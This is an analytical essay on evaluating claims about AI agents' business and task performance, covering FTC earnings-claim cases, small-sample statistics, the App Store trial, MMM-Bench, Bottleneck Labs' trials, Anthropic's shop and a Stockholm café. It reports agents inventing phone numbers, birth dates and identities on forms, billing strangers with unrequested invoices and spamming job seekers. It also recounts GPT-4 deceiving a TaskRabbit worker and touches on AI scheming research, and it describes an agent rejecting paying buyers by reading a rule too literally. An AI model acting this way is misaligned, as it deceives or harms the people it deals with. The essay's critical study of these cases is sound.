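In the United States, a company that tells customers how much they will earn needs evidence for the claim. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, and its Business Opportunity Rule adds requirements for anyone who sells a way to go into business. A seller covered by the rule who makes an earnings claim must give buyers a written statement that includes the dates when people achieved those earnings and the number and percentage of earlier buyers who earned at least as much. Demonstrations of agents usually leave out both the time window and the base rate.

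The FTC has used these powers against sellers of online shops supposedly run by AI. It accused Click Profit of falsely claiming to use advanced AI and of promising customers that shops on Amazon and other sites would earn them hundreds of thousands of dollars. A court halted the business in March 2025. That August the FTC announced a proposed settlement that would permanently ban the operators from selling business opportunities. It included judgments of $13.6 million and $7.3 million, partly suspended because the operators couldn't pay. The FTC's website still listed the case as pending in June 2026. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describes a similar case against FBA Machine, which ended in a permanent ban. According to the FTC, FBA Machine took more than $15 million for "AI-powered" shops.

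Air AI sold software that it said could replace human customer service staff, along with business coaching and licences to resell its services. In August 2025 the FTC alleged that the company had told customers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and that some had lost as much as $250,000. The National Law Review dates the settlement to 24 March 2026, and Tech Jack Solutions' *FTC Bans Air AI Technologies Owners and Levies $18M Judgment* reports that it became final on 13 April. The settlement bans the company and its owners from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence. The judgment was for $18 million, but the FTC required them to pay only $50,000 because they couldn't afford the rest. Like the other companies, Air AI settled, so the accusations were not tested at trial.

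The FTC has become more lenient in some other AI cases. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 the agency cited the Trump administration's AI policy when it set aside an order against Rytr, a writing assistant it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews. But the FTC still targets earnings claims. DLA Piper (2026) quotes its promise to act against companies that deceive people about what their AI products can do "or the sales they will generate".

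None of these cases involved a hobbyist who posted his agent's revenue. Someone who reports only what his own agent earned has promised nobody an income, and the Business Opportunity Rule probably doesn't apply to him. His position changes if he sells a guide or a ready-made agent and uses the figure to suggest that buyers can expect the same. Even an accurate figure could deceive them if hardly any of his earlier customers had come close to it.

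## What a single case can and cannot establish

One success can prove an existence claim, such as "an agent did this once", provided the agent really did the work. Selective reporting doesn't change this. If 999 agents fail to get an app published and one succeeds, an agent has still published an app, even if no operator reports a failure. One success is poor evidence about rate claims, such as "agents usually do this", and almost no evidence about comparative claims, such as "this agent does it better than another agent, a person or a script".

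### One success in one attempt

If an agent succeeds at its only attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. An agent with a true success rate of p has probability p of succeeding on a single attempt, so the interval excludes only rates below 2.5%. The result is consistent with anything from an agent that fails 97 times in 100 to one that never fails.

More successes narrow the interval slowly. If an agent succeeds in all of n attempts, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n), which is 48% after five attempts, 69% after ten and 83% after twenty. These limits are valid only if the operator would have reported a failure. In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.5%, each of the five lucky operators could have calculated an interval from 2.5% to 100%, which excludes the true rate.

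Comparing two agents takes even more runs. If one agent succeeds once and another fails once, the confidence intervals for their success rates overlap almost completely. Even if the first agent always succeeds and the second always fails, each needs four runs before the difference is significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test, the usual test for small samples.

An existence claim can also be true without showing any capability. If a million agents each buy a lottery ticket, the claim "an agent won the lottery" may well be true, but it wouldn't show that the winner is good at lotteries. A single success is evidence of capability only when luck is a bad explanation for it.

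### The case for small samples

Kapoor and colleagues make the strongest case for learning from a few runs. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent a long, messy real-world task, help it past obstacles unrelated to the skill they are testing, and study the record of what it did. In the essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues concede that such trials are easy to dismiss as unscientific because each has "a sample size of 1".

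Their main reply is that researchers need large samples only to measure average performance. Their own aim is to find out the best an agent can do with plenty of money and some help, because something that is possible today under favourable conditions may soon be cheap and common. A company that has to deal with the consequences would rather hear about the first success than wait until success is typical, and a single case can give that early warning by showing that success is possible.

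Cost is another reason to run a demonstration only once. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. A hundred repetitions would have cost about $2 million. It is also practical for a person to solve a CAPTCHA for an agent in one run, but not in hundreds.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that when the chance of success is low, one success may show that a task is feasible but reveal little about a typical attempt. Results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents, so single trials can't rank agents. Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly, partly because the internet keeps changing, and an agent may have looked up a solution instead of working it out. Judging the result often takes an expert, and the logs can be too long for anyone to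 be sure of catching everything.

Better tools for reading logs can reveal a great deal about a single run, but they don't solve the problem of sample size. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents software for analysing long runs and demonstrates it on one that generated almost 13 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. It warns that such analysis doesn't make up for too few runs.

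### The App Store trial

Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app. They were more interested in the publishing process than in the coding, which they already knew agents could do. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, write a privacy policy and post it online, prepare screenshots, fill in Apple's questionnaires and respond to any reviewers' objections.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, with a virtual Mac and accounts for email, GitHub and Apple's developer service. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model costs. Two dry runs exposed faults in the setup, and the researchers stopped both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. They told the agent that they were evaluating it, that they would count unnecessary requests for help against it, and that it could hand over tasks such as CAPTCHAs.

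In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

Four of the five human interventions weren't the agent's fault, according to Kapoor and colleagues:

- Someone had to log in to the Apple developer account.
- Someone had to approve security prompts, because Apple blocks simulated clicks on them.
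- Someone had to restart OpenClaw after a crash.
- Someone had to give permission for the final release.

The fifth came when the agent lost track of its login details and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the ones it already had. The agent then found a stored key that let it keep checking the app's status without logging in. The researchers acknowledge that it was a judgement call whether to blame the crash on the software or the agent.

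The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty. Partway through, without being asked, the agent passed the checks to cheaper assistant agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

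The agent also made a mistake that nobody noticed at the time. Apple's form asked for a telephone number, and the agent entered one reserved for use in fiction instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers discovered the invention only when they studied the logs. They suspect that they may have encouraged it by telling the agent that requests for help would count against it. An operator who promises his readers a fully autonomous agent may give his agent the same incentive, and few operators read their logs so closely. (Publishing the logs is one of six recommendations that Kapoor and colleagues make for reporting such trials.)

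Publicity could hardly have caused the app's approval, because Apple made that decision before anyone could download the app from the store. The counterfactual is also much clearer than it is for revenue, since the app would not be in the store if nobody had built and submitted it. If the researchers had counted downloads instead, their own 8,000-word essay announcing that the app was live would have been operator promotion.

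Human help could still have confounded the result, so the list of interventions is important. With that list, the trial is good evidence that an agent with the right accounts can publish a simple app almost by itself. It is weak evidence about quality, since Apple approved an app whose sound switch does nothing and whose store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

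### Learning from failures

A single failure is harder to interpret than a single success. In a follow-up, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving it six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing for a conference. They scored its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

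Two failures in two attempts are compatible with any success rate from 0% to 84%. The argument that the agents couldn't do the research therefore rests mainly on how they failed. They did all the engineering without help but gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying a new approach. They finished with more than half of the credit unspent.

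To check whether the setup was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software. This agent made the opposite mistake, spending its whole $3,000 in just over two days, and again produced nothing new. A quirk of the first setup is therefore a less likely explanation, although this was only a second attempt at the same question. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they designed the trials and read the logs.

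The conclusion applies to the models tested in the summer of 2026, which didn't include Anthropic's strongest. One good paper by a newer agent could overturn it. The App Store success, by contrast, would still stand however many later attempts failed.

An AI-written paper is evidence of capability only if it is good, and acceptance at a conference doesn't establish that. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the acceptances. An accepted paper is therefore weaker evidence of capability than a published app, because persistence and lucky reviewer assignments could explain the acceptance.

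### Talking apes and scheming machines

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by a dozen researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is the best-known warning against anecdotes about AI. It compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its makers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". She may have invented a word, or she may have just named two things in front of her. To tell which, someone would have had to count how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense, but the researchers wrote down mainly the impressive cases.

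Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. He recorded every training session, and after many hours of studying the videos, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange. Terrace published his results in 1979, and funding for the field collapsed.

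One of the AI stories that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, like many one-person demonstrations, leaves unclear how much a human contributed. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described the model trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and deceiving him by pretending to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

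An operator who talks to his agent all day can prompt it unintentionally, as the trainers of the chimpanzee Nim did. Eliason, for example, may have thought he was only making conversation when he remarked to Felix that the solution to some problem could be a product.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that anecdotes are enough when the worry is about the worst case. They give the example of a tennis player who calls her opponent's serve out when it was in. She may have cheated or made a mistake, and only a pattern of such calls would show which. I think this is right about tendencies but not about every capability. A player who serves at 200 km/h once has shown that she can, because nobody serves that fast by mistake.

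A researcher who worked on several of the criticised papers largely accepted the complaint about anecdotes. But he defended single cases as existence proofs, and pointed out that one exception is enough to disprove a rule such as "the model always behaves as specified".

Summerfield and colleagues concede that their analogy is imperfect, because apes stay much the same from year to year while AI models improve every few months. Waiting for every possible control could therefore make a finding obsolete before anyone reads it. They still think researchers have favoured speed too much.

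The analogy also applies less well to what agents make than to what they intend. Washoe's "water bird" was impressive only if she meant it in a particular way. We don't have to interpret an agent's intentions to see that an app is in the App Store, but someone still has to establish who did the work.

### Effects too large to explain away

*When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) examines when doctors are right to accept a treatment without a controlled trial. One of its examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. At a nurse's suggestion, the mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, a technique called the "mother's kiss", and the bead came out.

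Suppose the bead had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds, and came out within ten seconds of the kiss. Glasziou and colleagues compare how fast beads come out with and without the treatment, counting half a success for the two hours in which nothing happened, so as not to divide by zero:

rate ratio = (1/1) / (0.5/720) = 1,440

If the kiss did nothing, the chance that the bead would come out in that period is about 1 in 720. As a rule of thumb, Glasziou and colleagues propose that an effect is probably real if the ratio is above 10 and the probability of so large a difference by chance is below 1%. Other causes rarely distort a medical comparison tenfold. Doctors drew badly wrong conclusions about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene from non-randomised evidence, but the ratios in those cases were only about 2.

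Removing one bead proves that the kiss can work, but not how often. Glasziou and colleagues warn that doctors are more likely to report successes than failures. They take the success rate from a series of 19 children, in which the kiss worked for 15. They would want a randomised trial to find out whether it works better than a similar technique.

A single case is most informative when the outcome without treatment is predictable. A stuck bead stays put, but a migraine goes away by itself, so one patient who recovers after taking a pill proves little. *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* (Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which a control group adds nothing because everyone knows what would happen without the treatment, or because the event can happen only with it.

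For agents, the threshold of 10 is far too low wherever publicity affects the outcome. The Reddit post by Earendel's operator drew over 13,000 times as many views as all the articles by Volner's agent. The products and sites were different, but the gap shows how much audiences can vary. An agent that sells ten or even a hundred times as much as another may simply have a better-known operator.

A computer-checked proof passes the test most easily. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument, and its result doesn't depend on how many followers the author has. If an agent takes one day to solve a problem that has been open for 50 years, the ratio is about 18,250. That exaggerates the achievement if hardly anyone was working on the problem, but the ratio could be much smaller and still exceed 10. The number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether the proof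 is correct. People still need to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the operator didn't supply the key idea. They also can't infer that the agent will solve the next problem.

A single working program can also be enough to show what agents can do. Carlini's compiler can compile Linux, the core of an operating system with millions of lines of code, which no program does by luck. The compiler would not exist if nobody had written it, and anyone can run it to check that it works. So this one case shows that Claude agents, with the setup Carlini gave them, could write a compiler that can compile Linux.

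Kapoor and colleagues report that the compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests but was less efficient than GCC, a standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. One of the first complaints from users was that it failed to compile "hello world", the first program most beginners write. Enthusiasts and critics argued about whether the compiler was impressive. Both had a point, because the enthusiasts were comparing it with what earlier agents could do and the critics with what a good engineer would produce.

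A month's revenue usually fails the test. Sales fluctuate anyway, and a new shop has no past sales for comparison. Even a single sale gives an enormous ratio when compared with having no shop at all, but a person or a script could have opened a shop too. Where past sales exist, the effects so far are small. The 127.7% rise at Skyfall's best business is a ratio of about 2.3, close to the ratios that misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy.

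Revenue from a single case could be evidence of an agent's effect under the right conditions. If a shop had taken about $250 a week for three years, then took $5,000 in its first week under an agent, its weekly revenue would have risen 20-fold. The chance that a one-off jump would fall in that particular week is 1 in 157, or 0.6%. I would believe that the agent had done something, as long as nothing else had changed that week. The operator would therefore have to tell no one about the experiment until the week was over.

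## What agents achieve in live markets when their operators do not promote them

In 2026 two research groups came close to running agents without any promotion by the operator, using some of the strongest models then available. Each group ran several agents at once in its main trial, and the agents sold very little.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The more informative trial is MMM-Bench, in which Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, had three models each invent and run five online businesses. All 15 businesses lost money, and ten sold nothing. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and loss of each one, so readers don't see only the best results.

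| Model | Loss of each business | Average loss | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 | $128 |

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a Stripe account, web hosting, a browser and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

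All 12 sales came through Google Ads. The agents did their own advertising, so these sales count as their work. Most of Claude's revenue came from same-day funeral programmes ($338) and reports for builders' energy permits ($316), which people buy because they need them rather than out of curiosity about an experiment.

Faisal doesn't mention whether Andon Labs kept the businesses secret while they were running. The announcement of the results on 5 December can't have brought in any customers, because the run was already over. Someone who already knew of a shop could have searched for its name and clicked on its ad, as eBay's regular customers did, but hardly anyone can have known the name of a shop that was three days old.

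The amount of human help is less clear. Faisal says the rules allowed none, yet he reports that Astra filed 21 requests for help and that Neon handled some tasks itself that the other two models sent to a human. He doesn't say how many requests were granted. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, which may explain some of its requests. Accepting the terms for it would have been an enabling intervention.

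Neon needed less help partly because it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude refused to enter a false one. Penalizing agents for requesting help rewards them for inventing answers, as with the made-up telephone number in the App Store trial.

The trial supports the claim that Claude can start with no audience and sell to strangers. Claude thought of products, built shops and found buyers within about three days, and four of its five businesses made at least one sale.

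However, Claude's businesses lost $1,013 on revenue of $698, so they must have spent about $1,711, or $156 for each sale of about $63. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Claude's eleven sales therefore imply about 650 clicks. At a rate of 4%, those clicks would have produced 26 sales and about $1,640, still slightly less than Claude spent.

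That 4% is not a proper comparison, because it comes from businesses that sell different products and most of which had presumably been running for more than three days. Five people given $1,000 each and 77 hours to do the same job might well have lost money too, but Andon Labs didn't test this.

### How much the ranking shows

MMM-Bench ranks the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. Andon Labs added that Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news item.

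Astra's lead over Claude could easily be luck. If it made no difference which of the two models ran a business, any five of their ten results were equally likely to be Astra's. There are 252 ways to choose five results from ten, and in 32 of them the total loss is no more than the $447 that Astra's businesses lost. The probability of a lead at least this large is 32/252, or 0.13. It doubles to 0.25 if equally large leads for Claude are counted too.

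Same Day Funeral Programs lost $503, half of Claude's total loss, even though it made two sales. Another week or another product could have changed the ranking.

Astra's lead over Neon is harder to attribute to luck. Only two of the 252 regroupings give a gap at least as large in Astra's favor, so the two-sided probability is 0.016. Multiplying this by three to correct for the three pairs of models compared gives 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold.

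Claude made 11 sales and Astra made none. Only 6 of 252 regroupings would give Claude all 11 sales, a probability of 0.024, or 0.048 if we also count those that would give Astra all 11. This is stronger evidence than there is for Astra's lead in profit, but anyone who tries several metrics after seeing the results is likely to find one that favours a particular model. Claude was probably better at selling, but nobody knows which of the two would lose less money next time.

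The results leave out the cost of computing, which Andon Labs did not publish. Including it would make both groups of agents look worse. In another trial, described below, computing cost about $400 per agent over 72 hours, compared with an average loss of $183 in MMM-Bench. The models and software were different, so $400 is only a rough guide, but computing could easily have cost more than everything else the agents paid for.

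### Eleven visitors

Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents by giving them real money and a computer, ran two trials before MMM-Bench. In July 2026 it put the model GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GutCheck, an iPhone app already on sale in the App Store, for 24 hours. The agent had $350 and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." According to Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

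The agent made some useful changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. One of its payment cards didn't work because of a fault Bottleneck Labs hadn't tested for. The agent lost three of its 24 hours because the web browser used up the computer's memory. The trial was a single run with many technical faults, so it can't show how well the model would run an app with working accounts.

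The agent found one promoter. It emailed Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and he allowed it to advertise the app on the group's forum. When a test for bots blocked the agent, it asked Roberts to post the message himself, and he agreed. Roberts presumably wouldn't have promoted the app if the agent hadn't asked, so any users his post brought in count towards what the agent achieved.

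In the second trial, seven models each received $300 and instructions to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned no revenue. They spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on their own computing. Almost every agent chose to stay idle for most of the run, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight.

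Eleven visitors are too few to test one product, let alone seven businesses. Even if 4% of visitors usually bought something, a group of 11 would buy nothing 64% of the time. As with the articles by Volner's agent, the result is better evidence about finding customers than about the products.

Claude's businesses in MMM-Bench had roughly 60 times as many visitors as the seven agents' did, because Claude's ads drew about 650 clicks, while the seven agents' ads were shown only 76 times in total. Claude Fable 5.2 is a newer model, which may explain part of the gap. But an agent without a working advertising account has to ask people for attention instead of buying it, so the tools may have mattered as much as the model.

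Bottleneck Labs stopped two of the seven agents early, after both had started sending bills to strangers, so the seven didn't all work under the same conditions for the whole run.

### Why a revenue target needs rules of conduct

One of the two agents, which used the model Qwen 3.8, sold audits of computer code. It sent free reports to people whose code was public and tried to sell them a fuller version. When email providers limited its messages, it turned to Stripe, which emails invoices to customers itself, and sent 50 invoices to people who had ordered nothing. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totalled $12,350. In its reasoning, the agent described this as "a legitimate sales action". The other agent, which used Grok 4.5, sent a further $81 in unrequested invoices for the same reason.

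Nobody paid, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. But the Qwen agent's invoices averaged $247, so if four recipients had carelessly paid, its revenue would have exceeded the $826 that all 15 businesses in MMM-Bench took in combined. The agent would then have ranked first by revenue because it billed strangers.

The Grok agent also collected about 780 email addresses of people looking for work and sent them advertisements for a CV-rewriting service. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. The agent would have caused any sale made this way, but such a sale would be poor evidence that it could run a business, because complaints and blocked accounts would soon make the method unworkable.

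Agents can also produce revenue without finding any customers. In the July trial, GPT-5.6 Sol paid a testing service $99.50 for 50 people to try the app, and set up the job so that the testers had a reason to buy it. If they had bought it, part of the operator's money would have come back as sales. The Grok agent paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs left out of the revenue. These payments would look genuine in a payment service's records, so someone has to check who the buyers were.

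The MMM-Bench rules prohibited most of this behaviour, but an agent can also lose sales by applying rules too strictly. Faisal reports that Astra read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away people ready to pay. Two agents' revenues are therefore comparable only if both agents had the same rules and somebody checked that they followed them.

### Two agents in a simulated market

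Another way to remove promotion is to replace real customers with simulated ones. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, an essay on the blog Inverted Passion, Chopra describes giving two agents the goal of earning money in a simulated world. When an agent searched the web, sent an email or checked its Bitcoin wallet, another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, wrote a plausible response.

The two agents had the same tools and almost the same instructions. Chopra told one that it had 10,000 tokens left and the other that it had 1 million. Chopra also told both that they would "die" if they ran out, and that every $100 they earned would buy another million tokens.

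Neither agent earned anything. The agent with 10,000 tokens kept working out what it could do with them, gave up on slow ideas and repeatedly reminded itself to stay within the law. The agent with 1 million tokens tried many more things. When a freelancing site asked for its real identity, it invented a name, birthday, address, phone number and education.

With one run of each kind, the difference could easily be chance, so it does not show that a larger budget makes an agent less honest. Chopra calls the study exploratory and asks for more rigorous tests.

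Even with more runs, it would be hard to say why the budget mattered. An agent that works longer reaches more forms with a field for its name, so it has more opportunities to lie. Researchers would have to compare agents that had reached the same form.

The earnings are even weaker evidence than the behaviour. The agent with 1 million tokens submitted five answers to small paid tasks and was waiting for approval when the run ended. Whether it got paid depended on what GPT-5.6 Terra wrote next, and no customer was involved. Both agents also suspected that they were in a simulation, and an agent that thinks nobody is real may lie more readily than it would in a real market. Another agent became more suspicious when it was told that the world was real.

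### Colleagues as customers

For about a month in the spring of 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money. The customers were real, but they worked for Anthropic, which was running the experiment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, but the agent was not told this.

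The agent didn't need to find customers, because everyone in the office knew about the shop. That helped its sales, but these customers were also unusually bad for its profits. They tried to make it misbehave, talked it into discounts and started a trend of ordering tungsten cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid. Yet one of them offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent failed to take the money. Ordinary office workers would probably have made fewer strange requests and bought fewer cubes, but it isn't obvious whether the shop would have done better or worse with them.

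The shop's results improved in the second phase, and weeks with a loss became rare. According to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on that phase, by December the shop had newer models, better tools, new instructions, a second agent as chief executive and a third that designed merchandise. It had also opened branches in New York and London. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic thinks the chief executive agent may even have held the shop back.

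Anthropic acknowledges that the agent also benefited because the company's staff, who were its customers, had grown tired of pressing it for deals. The most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's name on it, which would be much harder to sell in another company's office.

Anthropic then lent the shop to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* to test it on new customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the vending machine went bankrupt after the reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock. The reporters were trying to break it, so they were no more typical as customers than Anthropic's staff were. But the bankruptcy does show how much this kind of agent's profit depends on who is buying.

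The other early machines had similar customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven of them, all in the offices of AI companies or companies close to the industry, with more than $14,000 in sales.

### A café in the news

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a Stockholm café managed by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. Mona advertised for staff, hired two baristas and gave them instructions over Slack. The café was open to the public, so its customers were no longer colleagues, but many may have read about it before they came.

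PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in over $4,000 in its first 14 days. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both payments, they made up almost a third of it. The start-up was paying for publicity, and a café that reporters write about can offer more of it than an ordinary one. Mona, the AI, negotiated the coffee deal itself, so it deserves some credit, but a human manager of the same famous café might have received the same offers.

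Sales boomed, but they did not cover spending. Futurism, citing the Associated Press, put total sales at $5,700 and spending at more than $16,000 out of a budget of $21,000. Some of the spending was on setup, and Mona had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins.

Such mistakes may have been good for business. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' description of a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas show customers the strangest things Mona has ordered. Mona once bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. A more sensible agent would have wasted less money but given journalists less to write about, so a worse agent could conceivably have attracted more customers.

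Press coverage confounds the sales of the Stockholm café run by the AI agent Mona, just as an operator's own posts would, because reporters would probably have come even if a much cruder program ran it. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit by a columnist who had already mentioned the café in an earlier column. It also reports that the café looks like any other coffee shop from outside, so some customers presumably go in because they want coffee. The sales figures don't separate these customers from those who came to see the AI.

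### Whether longer runs would look better

Any new business without customers, reviews or a place in the search results will struggle in its first three days. Firms spend years building a reputation, so it would be unfair to conclude from a 77-hour test like MMM-Bench that an agent can't sell. In that time an agent can buy ads, but it has little chance of being found through ordinary search and can't benefit from repeat customers. A builder who was happy with one energy report may soon need another, which would make the $156 that Claude spent on each sale look less wasteful, though few people who buy a funeral programme will soon need a second.

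So these trials are poor evidence of the most that agents could achieve, but better evidence of how little an agent starts with when its operator doesn't promote it to their own audience.

More time can also make things worse if an agent has already earned a bad reputation. After less than three days, the Grok agent's CV service had a public thread of complaints, and email providers had started blocking the Qwen agent.

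The best evidence that agents do better when given more time comes from Anthropic's office shop. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the shop was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better. He has an interest in the agent's success and had no human-run shop to compare it with. Anthropic had also replaced the model and the tools along the way, so the improvement doesn't show how much reputation alone helps.

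Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco had to find its own customers. It opened on Union Street in April 2026 with an AI manager called Luna, which decided everything from prices to staff, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. In September Slashdot summarised a visit by an SFGate reporter, who found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast. One visit is only an anecdote, and the products may have been the problem. But the shop had been open for five months and in the news from the start, so a lack of time or publicity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

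## Experimental controls that separate the agent from its promoter

An agent without promotion usually attracts too few visitors for anyone to judge its work. An operator can instead give the agent's shop and a comparison shop exactly the same amount of promotion. If the agent's shop then sells more, its audience can't be the reason.

A split link is the simplest way to separate the agent's effect from its promoter's. The operator writes his post as usual, but the link opens a small program that sends each visitor at random to one of two shops, one run by the agent and the other by a plain substitute. Both shops get their visitors from the same post at the same time, and a cookie keeps returning visitors in the shop they first saw.

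Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, did something similar with 14.8 million visitors to 100 commercial websites, randomly assigning them to no sales agent, an agent called Javo or an agent built on a general-purpose model. The two agents had the same chat window, greeting, tools and instructions, so only the model differed. Tannenbaum's company sells Javo, so the results should be treated with more caution than the design. His main measure, revenue per visitor, included people who never opened the chat. A hobbyist should also count everyone who arrives through the link. If he counts only people who stayed for a minute, a shop that drives casual visitors away will look better than it is.

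A split link also makes some of the problems with visitor statistics harmless. Bots that follow the link land in both shops about equally, so they lower both conversion rates without favouring either. The visitor counts can also be used to check the link. If 4,600 visitors divide into 2,500 and 2,100, the program that splits them is almost certainly faulty, because chance would rarely move either count more than 70 from 2,300.

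Sometimes one link can't serve both products, for instance because a marketplace hosts them. The operator then has to promote them separately, and equal numbers of posts may not bring equal attention. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) had 11 scientists tweet about research papers. An account with 39,429 followers averaged 2.3 clicks per tweet, while one with 9,909 followers averaged 54.2. The papers came from different journals, which may explain much of the gap, but follower counts were a poor guide to clicks.

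Promoting products on a fixed routine helps separate the agent's effect from the operator's. In the trial described in *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, a medical journal posted about each promoted article on a set schedule, with similar layouts and a mix of weekdays and times. An operator could do the same for two products and toss a coin to decide which gets the Monday morning slot.

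Promoting neither product also treats them equally, but the agent then has to find its own customers, as in MMM-Bench.

### The plain substitute

The choice of competitor determines what the experiment reveals about the agent. A template shop, with a ready-made design and a product someone wrote in an hour, tests whether the agent adds anything beyond having something for sale. A script that follows fixed rules, such as cutting the price by 10% after a day without a sale, tests whether the agent's judgement is better than a crude routine. A person with the same budget and deadline tests whether the agent could replace someone, but this comparison is the most expensive because the person has to be paid.

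Tannenbaum reports three different results for the same agent, Javo. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent. Among people who used the chat, 21.6% more bought something or became a customer lead with Javo than with the general-purpose model. Against human staff there was practically no difference, with rates of 11.26% and 11.20%. The measures aren't identical, but someone who hears only that "the agent raised sales" can't tell which comparison the seller means.

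A good default control is whatever would have happened without the agent. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments at an online retailer. One compared an AI tool for answering shoppers' questions with an automatic reply, because those shoppers normally got one. Another compared human-written product descriptions with the same descriptions plus AI-written ones, which could show what the AI text added but not whether it could replace the human text.

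An operator who builds the substitute himself can easily make it too weak, even without meaning to. He should ask someone else to build it, or use a popular template unchanged.

### Who knows which shop is which

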